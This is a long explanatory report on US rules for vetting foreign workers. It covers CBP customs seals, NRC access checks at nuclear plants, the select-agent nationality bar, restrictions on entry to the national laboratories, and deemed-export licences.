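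National figures are vaguer. The union told WBUR in 2025 that at least 600 immigrants across the country had lost their jobs because of recent policy changes combined. It says in its complaint that thousands of members have lost their seals or may soon lose them. All these counts come from the union, and CBP did not answer WBUR's questions.

SEIU and the four cleaners sued on March 13, 2026. They argue that CBP changed its interpretation of the rules without explaining why or considering people who had relied on the old one for decades, and that it broke its own rule on written notice. They also say that the Constitution entitles workers to a hearing before they lose a seal. SEIU cites one member who lost a job over a letter that CBP later admitted was based on mistaken information. The plaintiffs want the court to restore the seals, strike down the new interpretation, and require hearings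 before any future revocation.

*Service Employees International Union v. Scott* (Pollard, 2026) summarizes the case, which is before Judge Patti Saris in federal court in Boston. The docket shows that in April she ordered CBP to hand over its records on the two disputed phrases on an expedited schedule. The union amended its complaint in July, and the government answered on August 20. On September 17 the workers asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The government plans to ask for summary judgment in its own favor, and on October 28 it requested more time. By mid-November the judge had not ruled on the merits or granted any relief. The docket lists no request for a preliminary injunction, so CBP has been free to keep applying the policy.

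A victory would not necessarily bring everyone back, because the old test still required a valid work permit. Law360's *Feds Say High Court Ruling Forecloses Haiti TPS Challenge* reports that the government has ended temporary protected status for Haiti and, after a Supreme Court ruling, has asked a judge in Washington to close the challenge to that decision. Paul could still qualify because his permit comes from his asylum application and runs until 2029, but a Haitian colleague who had only protected status could not. Workers from countries that keep the status will have to renew more often, because a federal judge in Massachusetts has refused to halt a one-year cap on their work permits, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Deport Asylum Seekers Over Unpaid Fees*. An airport that follows TSA's instruction to deactivate badges when work authorization ends would have to check those workers'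 papers every year, and a worker who renewed late could lose her access even if she remained eligible.

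## Nuclear plants and the judgment of each worker

Nuclear plant operators do their own vetting under 10 CFR 73.56, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. They must have "high assurance" that each worker is trustworthy and reliable enough not to pose an unreasonable risk. The NRC treats "high assurance" as equivalent to "reasonable assurance," the usual wording in nuclear regulation, so the standard is less strict than it sounds.

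Contractors may carry out the checks, but only the operator may grant access. The rule also covers people who never visit the plant, if their work lets them take electronic actions that could harm its safety, security or emergency response.

A plant must grant access to anyone the NRC has certified as suitable, so the agency can override an operator's refusal. Under a companion rule, 10 CFR 73.57 (eCFR, *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*), the plant need not fingerprint International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors whom the NRC has certified. Many of those inspectors are presumably foreign nationals.

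### From consent to a decision

The check begins with the applicant's signed consent. If she withdraws it, her application ends, and other plants can see that she withdrew it. She must also disclose her personal history, and lying about it is reason enough to refuse her. The operator or its contractor then makes the following checks.

| Check | What the rule requires | What differs for someone from abroad |
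|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirm that the Social Security number is the applicant's, and compare any fingerprint results | Confirm the visa status that a foreign national claims |
| Employment | Question employers from the past three years, or since the applicant turned 18 if that is more recent | Nothing; foreign employers count |
| Education, if claimed in place of work | Confirm enrollment and grades | Nothing |
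| Credit | Review the full record from a national credit agency | If US credit history covers less than the past seven years, seek information from the other country |
| Character | Ask references from outside the applicant's close family and household | Nothing |
| Criminal history | Review the whole FBI record | Nothing; the rule does not ask for foreign police records |
| Psychology | Give a standard test, followed in some cases by an interview | Nothing |

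A "reviewing official" at the plant weighs the results together. The official may refuse an applicant as soon as disqualifying information turns up, but may approve one only after evaluating all the required information. Section 73.56 has no list of disqualifying crimes like the one for port workers, so an old conviction does not automatically disqualify an applicant. An operator also cannot refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissal, or an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome.

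A psychologist or psychiatrist sets cutoff scores for the psychological test in advance, and applicants whose scores suggest a problem must have an interview. Reactor operators, armed guards and the people who administer or secure the plant's networks need an interview whatever their scores.

Vetting continues after approval. Everyone with access must report their own arrests and any worrying behavior by colleagues. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for the most sensitive jobs.

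### Years spent abroad

Suppose a French engineer moved from Lyon to Georgia a year ago on an L-1 visa, and her company now wants to send her into a reactor building. The employment check covers the past three years, two of which she worked in France. If her French employer does not answer within three business days, the operator or contractor must record that and confirm the job through another source. The rule requires only a "best effort," which allows for employers that have closed or won't talk to a foreign caller.

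She has only a year of American credit history, so the plant must also seek information about her finances from a bank or similar body in France. The plant must document its attempts, but they don't have to succeed. An American who had spent the past decade in Lyon would face the same inquiry, because this part of the rule depends on where people have lived, not their nationality.

Because the employment check goes back only three years, a colleague who left France four years ago could get access without anyone contacting a French employer, although the plant would still have to ask about his finances there. The rule does not require a French police certificate for either worker, and the FBI record may omit foreign crimes. An operator may ask for more, but the regulation requires fairly little information about the years before someone arrived.

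### Validating a visa holder's status

Section 73.56(d)(3) requires plants to validate a foreign national's claimed "non-immigration status." The phrase evidently means the nonimmigrant status of visa holders, so the clause seems not to cover green-card holders. Plants must still confirm green-card holders' identity and Social Security numbers.

As part of verifying identity, a nuclear operator must check whether a worker has told the truth about her immigration status. The regulation does not name any acceptable statuses, whereas TSA checks a port worker's status against a list of them.

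Plants have sometimes neglected this check. In 2002 the NRC learned that someone had gained unescorted access to a reactor site using a fraudulent Social Security number and an alien registration card. The agency urged operators to be more careful, and in 2007 it gave them free access to SAVE, a USCIS database for checking immigration status. In March 2009 the NRC added the duty to validate status to its regulation. In October 2017, investigators from the NRC and the Department of Homeland Security found several cases in which plants had cleared foreign nationals whose status did not allow them to work there.

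Those cases led the NRC to issue a notice, *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026), on February 2. The notice reminds operators to check a visa holder's status against reliable sources other than the worker before granting access. The agency did not name the plants, say how many workers were involved or accuse any of them of planning harm. A worker with the wrong visa is not necessarily a saboteur, but a plant that overlooks this problem might also overlook a false identity.

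An early draft of the reminder, announced in the NRC's *Clarification of Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2020), made the same basic demand but was blunter about the cause. It said that operators had failed to verify status properly and had let people in to work on visas that do not permit work. The agency published four versions before the final one, so the reminder came more than eight years after the 2017 discoveries. It creates no new requirement, and operators don't have to reply.

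According to NRC staff, a plant operator that wants to use SAVE first signs an agreement with the agency. For each worker, the operator enters a name, date of birth and identifying number, such as the one on an I-94 arrival record, and selects "employment" as the purpose. If the database returns a photograph, the operator compares it with the worker's document. An answer usually arrives within minutes.

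If SAVE shows that a visa holder has temporary permission to work, the plant has met its duty and doesn't have to check whether the visa allows this kind of work. A recent graduate on F-1 practical training, who can't get a port card, could presumably pass this part of the nuclear check.

If SAVE shows no work authorization for someone coming to work at the plant, the plant should normally refuse access, but it may consider other evidence. Some business visitors, for example, may lawfully do business in the US without work authorization. A German turbine specialist on a short visit under the Visa Waiver Program might therefore get unescorted access, whereas a port would normally expect a specially annotated visa.

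Contractors can't use SAVE, but they can use E-Verify, a federal system that compares a new hire's paperwork with government records. Instead of using a database, plants may also have a qualified expert examine the worker's documents for forgery. This is probably the weakest method, because the expert has no independent source to check the documents against. The expert could detect a fake visa but might miss a genuine one that the government has since canceled. When time is short, the plant can bring the worker in under escort instead.

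### No barred nationality

Section 73.56 does not bar any nationality. An Iranian or Chinese engineer must pass the same checks as a Canadian one, although separate export rules may limit the nuclear technology the plant can show any of them.

The guidance on carrying out these checks does not add a bar on non-citizens. Plants can follow NEI 03-01, a standard written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a draft guide issued in June, still endorses the standard as an acceptable way to meet the rule, subject to several conditions. None of the conditions excludes people by nationality.

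The fingerprinting rule also forbids operators from using FBI records in a way that discriminates by national origin. This protection covers only the use of those records, not the rest of the decision, and it doesn't mention citizenship.

### When the operator refuses

An operator that finds a problem in an applicant's FBI record must show her the record before making a final decision against her. She gets at least ten days to begin a challenge. If she does, the operator must wait for the FBI to confirm or correct the record before refusing her on that basis.

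When refusing a worker unescorted access could affect her job, the operator must explain why, let her provide more information and offer an impartial review by managers who were not involved in the decision. She can ask for the information behind the decision, although the operator may withhold the names of its sources. She cannot have unescorted access during the review.

Because nuclear plants judge each worker individually, a foreign worker who is refused access can contest more than a port applicant with the wrong visa can. She can show that a recent extension is missing from a database, or explain a debt or a dismissal. However, the reviewer works for the company that refused her, and section 73.56 does not provide an appeal to the NRC or a judge.

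A refusal at one plant also affects the worker's access to others, because operators share their decisions. Another plant can't let her into its protected areas, even with an escort, until she has gone through the full initial process again. A visitor no plant has vetted can enter with an escort, so a failed application can leave someone worse off than if she had never applied.

The rule is more lenient about delays. If an operator suspends a worker's access because part of her check is late through no fault of her own, it must not record the suspension as a refusal. This should help workers whose former employers are overseas and slow to reply.

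### Relying on the employer

Judging each worker individually avoids the harshest results of a list. CBP took away Raquel Molina's customs seal because of her immigration category, despite her 27 years at Logan Airport. A nuclear operator vetting someone like her would have to look at conduct as well as papers. The nuclear check also covers things that can't be learned from immigration status, such as money trouble, a dismissal for dishonesty or a sudden change in behavior. Citizens can become insider threats too, and operators have some chance of detecting them with this kind of vetting.

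This vetting takes a lot of work, however, because someone has to telephone employers, interview references and arrange a psychological test for every new applicant. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen these and other rules, estimates that the changes would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how one discounts future savings. Access checks account for only part of that total, which also covers changes to drug testing, physical security and much else.

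"Trustworthy and reliable" is also a vague standard, and two officials could reasonably disagree about the same person. Foreign workers may be at a disadvantage even if the official is fair, because they often have short American credit histories and references who are harder to reach. An official can approve someone only if the information supports trusting her, so missing records can count against her. It is hard to tell how large this effect is, because the NRC's notices on visa holders contain no figures on how often plants refuse such workers.

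The operator also has its own interests. A company that urgently needs a specialist may rush her check, and one with plenty of candidates may avoid a foreign applicant whose history would take longer to verify. The 2017 cases show that plants can fail at even a fairly simple part of the process. To limit such failures, the rule requires an audit about every two years by auditors independent of the program's managers. The NRC also inspects plants, but it doesn't decide on individual workers.

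### New reactors and the proposal to loosen the rule

Some new reactors qualify for a lighter rule, 10 CFR 73.120 (eCFR, *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*), because their designs pose a lower security risk. The rule accompanies Part 53, a licensing framework that the NRC finalized in March 2026. The operator still decides whether each person is trustworthy and reliable and must still check credit and FBI records. Colleagues must still report worrying behavior.

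The lighter rule does not require a psychological assessment, and the operator updates the FBI check every ten years instead of every five. It has no separate clause on immigration status. Most of its background check comes from Part 37, the NRC's security rules for certain radioactive materials, which the NRC proposed to revise in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026). A visa holder at one of these reactors may therefore face a less specific check of her status than she would at an older plant. She would still have the right to correct and explain the information about her before a final refusal.

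In June 2026 the NRC proposed opening the lighter rule to more plants. To qualify, an operator would have to show that attackers could not cause the combination of damage needed for a serious release, even if nobody on site intervened. For other plants, the proposal would end repeat credit checks and delete section 73.56's requirement to validate visa status. The agency had reminded operators of that requirement less than five months earlier.

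The NRC argues that this would give plants flexibility, and that plants would still report access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the terrorist watchlist. This reporting seems a poor substitute for checking immigration status, since someone working on a tourist visa is unlikely to be on a terrorist watchlist.

Operators would no longer have to check a visa holder's status, though the NRC draft guide still recommends doing so through a federal database or a document expert. The draft also tells them to validate "either" the Social Security number or, for foreign nationals, the claimed status, whereas the current rule requires both. The word "either" may just be careless drafting.

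The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the package would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defenses against terrorist attacks. The group was criticizing the whole package, not the clause on foreign nationals in particular.

The public comment period closed on July 27, and the proposal was apparently still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order behind the proposal. Until the NRC adopts the proposal, plants must still validate a visa holder's status before granting unescorted access.

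## Select agents, national laboratories and bars on named nationalities

An Iranian national without a green card commits a crime by handling the anthrax bacterium, even if her record is spotless. A laboratory that works with anthrax therefore can't resolve doubts about her by calling her former employers and interviewing her references, as a nuclear plant could if she applied there as an engineer.

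Congress wrote a similar rule in 2024 for the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, but it named different countries. It wrote the pathogen rule to keep dangerous germs away from terrorists, whereas the weapons-laboratory rule was meant to stop rival governments from learning what American scientists know, which is closer to current fears about AI.

### Who may not handle a select agent

The nationality bar is in 18 U.S.C. 175b, the criminal statute on select agents. The statute lists nine kinds of "restricted person," and most of them closely resemble the categories of people whom federal law bars from owning a gun. They include anyone who has ever been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison or committed to a mental institution, with no time limit. Some of the felonies that disqualify port workers stop counting after a number of years, so a person with an old conviction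 might be allowed to work at a port but not with select agents.

Clause (G) bars nationals of countries that support terrorism, except green-card holders. It also bars anyone, regardless of nationality, who acts for such a country's government or officials or works under their direction or control. Congress added the words about acting for a government in December 2004, along with a separate clause on members and agents of terrorist organizations.

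An Iranian with a green card may therefore work with select agents unless he takes orders from the Iranian government, which would also disqualify a US citizen, wherever she was born. It is much harder to find out who secretly works for a foreign government than to check someone's nationality on a passport.

The exemption doesn't cover refugees or asylees, so an Iranian dissident with US asylum is still barred until he gets a green card. TSA would accept him at a port immediately. The statute also has no rule for people who may have two nationalities, such as the Iranian-born Canadian engineer in Seattle.

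Section 175b has no waiver procedure. It exempts authorized US government activities, but a university can't request an exception for a student.

The statute restricts only materials, so an Iranian student may read everything published about anthrax. He may also work with strains that regulators have excluded from the select-agent list, typically because they are too weak to be dangerous, and a sympathetic supervisor might be able to design a project around one. For smallpox, by contrast, Congress barred everyone, including citizens, from possessing the virus except under the authority of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and set a minimum sentence of 25 years.

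### The FBI's security risk assessment

Before a Brazilian microbiologist can join an anthrax project, her laboratory must decide that she has a legitimate reason to handle the bacterium. The laboratory, which must register with the government, then sends her name and identifying details to HHS and the Attorney General, and the FBI conducts a security risk assessment.

The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires a search of criminal, immigration, national-security and other suitable federal databases. The FBI looks for evidence that someone is a restricted person, and checks whether any federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent organization, or being an agent of a foreign power.

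A laboratory must refuse access to a restricted person. If an agency merely suspects someone, HHS decides, in consultation with the Attorney General, whether to limit or refuse that person's access. The law is therefore stricter here with an Iranian doctoral student whom nobody suspects of anything than with someone the FBI suspects of helping terrorists. HHS would presumably refuse the suspect too, but it can weigh the evidence first.

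The law requires the laboratory to resubmit the Brazilian researcher's name at least every five years, and the select-agent regulations shorten this to three. If she works with the agents that regulators consider most dangerous, including anthrax and Ebola, the laboratory must also assess her suitability itself and keep watching for problems. She might therefore go through both a records search and an individual assessment similar to the one nuclear plants make.

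She can ask HHS to review a refusal, but the department may rely on sensitive evidence it doesn't show her. A review could help if the FBI had confused her with someone else.

The Department of Agriculture regulates germs that threaten crops and livestock. Its parallel law, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, uses the same databases and list of restricted persons. Anyone who transfers an agent to a person they have reason to believe is unregistered faces up to five years in prison.

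### Who is a state sponsor of terrorism

Only Iran, Cuba and North Korea are now on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to NOTUS's *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*. Syria had been on the list since 1979. Secretary of State Marco Rubio removed Syria on August 24, 2026, after giving Congress the 45 days' notice that the law requires, according to VOA's *Syria No Longer Designated State Sponsor of Terrorism*.

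A Syrian graduate student on an F-1 visa could not lawfully handle a select agent on August 23, but the bar on her nationality presumably ended the next day because Rubio rescinded Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism. According to the law firm Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation*, he acted under statutes that include the Foreign Assistance Act and the Arms Export Control Act. Section 175b relies on designations under both. Rubio cited the new Syrian government's conduct and promises, and he hoped the change would help Syria's economy recover.

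Presidents use the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism to put pressure on governments. Designation restricts foreign aid, defense exports and certain financial transactions, as Jackson and Pitas (2026) note in *US removes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism list*. It also affects scientists, although the State Department did not design the list with biologists in mind.

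The list can change quickly. President Obama took Cuba off it in 2015, and President Trump put Cuba back in the last days of his first term. President Biden ordered its removal just before leaving office, and Trump reversed that order when he returned. The Week's *Why Cuba and 3 other countries are on the State Sponsors* quotes a Politico report that the new administration did not immediately explain the reversal. A Cuban scientist who started work on a select agent in 2016 would have had to stop in 2021 unless she had obtained a green card by then.

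The State Department also keeps a list of countries that don't cooperate fully with US counterterrorism efforts, which people easily confuse with the list of state sponsors. In 2025 the department named Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as not fully cooperating, BusinessWorld reported. Section 175b does not use the non-cooperation list, so a Venezuelan on a work visa may still apply to handle select agents.

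### A Chinese postdoc and an Iranian one

China is not a designated sponsor of terrorism. If a Chinese and an Iranian postdoctoral researcher join the same anthrax laboratory on H-1B visas, the FBI may clear the Chinese researcher, but the law requires the laboratory to refuse the Iranian. The same holds even if the Iranian has lived in the US for ten years and the Chinese researcher arrived last month.

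The clause on acting for a foreign government has the same gap. It applies only to governments on the terrorism list, so a scientist who works under the direction of the Chinese government is not a restricted person. HHS could still refuse him, but only if an intelligence agency reasonably suspected him of being a foreign agent.

This makes more sense given that Congress passed the statute in October 2001, during the anthrax letter attacks. Congress was worried about terrorists getting biological agents, so it borrowed a list of governments that support terrorists. The list is much less suitable for stopping a rival state's spies.

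The nationality bar probably does little harm to American research overall, because few scientists from Cuba or North Korea work in the US on visas and the bar mostly affects Iranians. It can be serious for an Iranian student, because it keeps her out of part of her field until she gets a green card. That may take longer than it used to, since green cards have been harder to get from inside the US since May 2026. The bar would do far more harm to research if Congress added China, because many more of the country's visiting scientists are Chinese.

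### The weapons laboratories

Three of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work mostly for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Citizens of "sensitive" countries have long needed a background review to enter the non-public areas of these three laboratories. In section 3112 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress kept the review and added a ban on citizens of four countries.

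The ban took effect on April 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, it applies to citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It covers non-public areas that directly support the NNSA's work at the three laboratories, nuclear weapons plants, and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. Congress moved the ban to the armed-forces title of the U.S. Code in December 2025 without changing its substance.

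Some citizens of the four countries may still enter:

- green-card holders, and people who are also US citizens
- anyone involved in an International Atomic Energy Agency inspection
- people taking part in exchanges on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or other binding agreement

The ban also doesn't apply to parts of a site that have no direct connection to the NNSA's work. This exemption matters for places such as the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore used by both weapons scientists and basic researchers. Congress said the department could divide such facilities when deciding which areas to close, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024).

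The Biden White House objected to an earlier House version that would have barred Chinese and Russian citizens from the security laboratories, saying the ban would severely limit contact with experts from those countries on preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The exemption for exchanges partly addresses that objection, but an informal meeting not covered by a binding agreement would still need a waiver.

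To grant one, the Secretary of Energy must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visitor enters:

1. The visit is in the national-security interest of the United States.
2. The visitor will not see classified or restricted data.
3. The department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks.
4. The background review found no previously unreported ties to the home country's military or intelligence services.

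Under the fourth condition, a Russian physicist who had served in the military could in theory get a waiver, but only if he disclosed that service in advance. But an Energy Secretary is unlikely to write to Congress on behalf of an ordinary postdoc, so the waiver is probably useful mainly for senior scientists and official visits.

Citizens of other countries on the department's sensitive list need only the background review. Officials ask the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence for information about the person, including any criminal history or evidence of espionage. Congress said this should take no more than 15 days, but did not make the deadline binding.

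### The senators' letter

The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted unanimously in June 2024 to go further and bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories unless they had green cards or waivers. Congress left this ban out of the final defense act but did tighten the screening of foreign visitors at every laboratory. It also required quarterly reports on how many citizens of the four countries seek access, according to *Testimony of Dr. Geraldine Richmond* (2025). Richmond, a chemist, was the department's under secretary for science and innovation under Biden.

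On January 13, 2026, Tom Cotton, who chairs the committee, and ten other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to impose a ban himself by denying Chinese nationals access to every national laboratory's sites, information and technology. They were particularly concerned about the Genesis Mission, which President Trump had launched two months earlier to build an AI and supercomputing platform for science at the laboratories.

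The senators write in their letter (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval for access in fiscal 2024. The figure includes approvals for access to information and technology, so it is not a count of people who entered a laboratory. It excludes green-card holders.

Cotton and Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate energy committee, wrote to Wright again in June with more detailed figures. Their letter (Senator Mike Lee's office, 2026) gives the following counts for Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025.

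| Type of access | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Formal employment | 2,100 |
| Use of on-site research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 times |

These figures can't be added together, because one person could appear in several rows and the last row counts uses, not people. The senators don't say how many of the 2,100 employees had green cards. Ambrose's *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (2024) reports that more than 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 foreign citizens given access in fiscal 2023 were Chinese or Russian, and that many of them presumably came to use the laboratories' scientific equipment.

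### Why the senators think vetting fails

In January, the senators gave three reasons for not relying on better vetting. They said that the department's counterintelligence office can't check all the Chinese visitors because there are too many, and that checks may miss people's links to the Communist Party because China hides them. They also said that a scientist with no such links "can be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what she has learned.

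The complaint about numbers supports hiring more investigators or admitting fewer people, but it does not show that vetting is impossible. Hidden links are a more serious problem. At a February 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), former under secretary Paul Dabbar said that during Trump's first term his team had found many people at the laboratories who were also working for China, some of them on nuclear weapons. The laboratories had evidently missed or tolerated these arrangements for some time, and department policy had allowed researchers to hold jobs with the Chinese government. But Dabbar's team found them once it looked, which suggests that vetting can work better than the senators think.

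The compulsion argument is different because it doesn't depend on anything the person has done. The senators named no Chinese law in January, but in their June letter Cotton and Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law, which they said obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand. Senator Jim Risch had made a similar point at the hearing, saying that a student may come with no bad intentions but the party will question him when he goes home. If so, a vetting officer can learn little from a clean record about what the student will eventually reveal.

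This is a reasonable worry, but a legal duty matters only as far as a government can enforce it. Chinese police can't arrest a physicist in Illinois, so their power over her depends on whether she plans to go back and whether she has relatives, property or a career in China. Vetting officers can ask about these things. Her answers won't prove that she would resist pressure, but officers can use them to distinguish a student who is due back in Beijing next year from someone who settled in Chicago long ago with her whole family.

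China tries to intimidate people abroad. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the hearing that the pressure on Chinese scientists at the laboratories is immense and can put them in an impossible position. But she opposed simply excluding them, and said that both "closing our eyes" and "closing our doors" would benefit China. She suggested agreeing on clear standards for visiting researchers and giving those who accept the standards a faster route to collaboration.

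The compulsion argument is also hard to reconcile with the exemption for green-card holders, who remain Chinese citizens and so would be subject to the intelligence law just as their colleagues on visas are. Cotton told the hearing that he was not talking about permanent residents. Yet the January letter treats them as part of the problem. It says they may add hundreds or thousands to the count, and its proposed ban on "Chinese nationals" mentions no exemption. People who have settled in the US may well be harder to pressure, which could justify the exemption. But that is a judgment about a person's ties, and vetters could make the same judgment about someone on a visa.

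### The case against a wider ban

Opponents made most of their arguments before the January letter, while Congress was considering earlier bans. The Energy Department said in 2024 that the Senate proposal would have a "significant impact" on the laboratories. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that international students earn 60% of US doctorates in computer science. He also mentioned Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from enemy countries and worked on the first atomic bomb. They are imperfect examples because both had settled in America, and today's rule would exempt immigrants with green cards.

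Richmond defended an alternative based on the research topic as well as the person. The department's risk matrix rates emerging technologies red, yellow or green, and the laboratories consult it when someone from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea asks for access. Red topics have the tightest controls. On less sensitive topics, the department encourages collaboration if it expects the US to benefit. Richmond was particularly worried about restricting open science, meaning work that researchers will publish anyway.

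Puglisi supports open science too, but she told the senators that scientists don't publish everything. The stolen material is often data, practical know-how and knowledge of what didn't work. A visitor who spends a year in a laboratory can learn much of this even if the final paper is public. The risk matrix therefore protects less than it seems to if officials rate a topic green only because its results will appear in a journal.

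How well the matrix works also depends on who makes the final decision. Dabbar said approvals had to come from his level in his time, but he had since heard that the department let individual laboratories decide many cases. He described a Chinese national who used a job at one national laboratory to get into an important quantum project at another government agency. Richmond described a stricter process: a laboratory's leaders and its counterintelligence officers both had to agree, and disputes went to her. She said no worrying cases had reached her, which could mean that the two groups were careful or that they rarely challenged each other.

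There is also some evidence of harm. According to a private intelligence report cited by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went to Chinese universities and research institutes between 1987 and 2021. Lee told the hearing that former laboratory researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles and submarines. Some of these scientists may have stolen secrets, but others may have taken better jobs and used what they knew. A ban on entry would stop both groups, but America would lose the work they would have done there. A check for spies would stop only the thieves it identified. How often people from particular countries spy is a separate question, which depends on the records of actual cases.

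A nationality ban is easier to justify at a weapons laboratory, where most closed areas contain something sensitive, than at one that mainly provides X-ray machines for outside scientists. The senators would presumably reply that AI research is now as sensitive as weapons research and takes place across all 17 laboratories. That is a good reason to protect the AI projects, but it doesn't explain why a Chinese astronomer should be barred from a neighboring building.

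### Bills to extend the ban

Cotton introduced the GATE Act in March 2025 to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the four countries. The bill would not affect green-card holders, according to NTD's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Ban Chinese Researchers From National Labs*. In June 2026, Senator Mike Lee's office said in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* that Democrats on the energy committee were blocking the bill.

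Representative Pat Harrigan then took up the idea in the House. His version would also revoke the access of visitors and assignees whom the laboratories have already approved, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). A researcher halfway through a two-year project would have to stop unless she received a waiver. The Energy Secretary could grant one if the benefits outweighed the risks, and would have to tell Congress within 30 days. This waiver would be easier to grant than the one for weapons laboratories, which requires notice before the visit.

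The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill in July that would withhold intelligence funding from the national laboratories unless they refuse entry to foreigners from countries of concern such as China, Russia and Iran. The committee's summary does not mention waivers or green cards. Laboratories that depend on intelligence contracts would have to comply, but those without any could presumably keep admitting Chinese scientists.

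### The country lists compared

A Chinese scientist on a visa may be able to handle anthrax but can't normally enter the closed areas of Los Alamos. The Los Alamos ban doesn't apply to a Cuban scientist on a visa, though she may need a background review, and she can't handle anthrax. Iranians and North Koreans fall under both bars. The export-licence rule groups countries differently from either bar.

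| List | Countries | What it was made for | Effect on workers without green cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sponsors of terrorism | Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Putting pressure on governments that support terrorism | They may not handle select agents |
| Countries not cooperating fully against terrorism | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela (2025) | Reporting to Congress on counterterrorism cooperation | None under the select-agent law |
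| Covered nations in the weapons-laboratory rule | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Keeping rival states out of nuclear weapons sites | They may not enter closed NNSA areas without a waiver or exemption |
| Energy Department's sensitive countries | Those the Energy Secretary names | Deciding which visitors need closer checks | They need a background review before entering closed NNSA areas |
| Energy Department's countries of concern | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Protecting emerging technology at all 17 laboratories | Controls depend on how sensitive the research topic is |
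| GATE Act (proposed) | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Extending the weapons-laboratory ban | They could not enter any national laboratory without a waiver |

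## Export licences for what foreign employees may see

If a chip designer in Texas explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague on an H-1B visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company may need a government licence before the colleague learns certain things, depending on the technology and the country she comes from. The rule doesn't stop the company from hiring her or letting her into the building.

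The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule for "dual-use" technology, which has civilian and military uses. Congress put the idea into statute in 2018. The Export Control Reform Act's definition of an export, reproduced in Civic Source's *§ 4801. Definitions*, includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States.

### What counts as a release

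In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the regulation that defines exports, technology is released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, such as a production line, or receives it in speech or writing.

BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A foreign employee whose badge opens a room containing controlled drawings has therefore not received an export if she never looks at them, although her employer might struggle to prove that she never did.

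Similarly, under the regulation, a foreign engineer who can reach a file only in encrypted form has not received its contents, provided the encryption and storage meet certain conditions. But a manager who gives her the decryption key, knowing that she will read technology that requires a licence, needs the same permission he would need to give her the technology itself.

The deemed export rule covers source code, the human-readable version of a program, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Letting a Russian employee use a controlled program in the office is not a deemed export, but her employer may need a licence to let her read its source code.

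Published information, patents, ordinary university courses and fundamental research are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* define fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A company that keeps its methods secret can't use the fundamental research exemption. But it needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's country, and many technologies are not on the Commerce Control List, the main list of items with export restrictions.

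### Whose country counts

BIS looks at the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Iranian-born engineer who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if Iran still considers her a national. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British for as long as he keeps that status. If the country is unclear, BIS weighs the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

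Emigration can change what someone may see at work. A Chinese citizen with permanent residency in Canada counts as Canadian under the dual-use export rules, but still counts as Chinese under the ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

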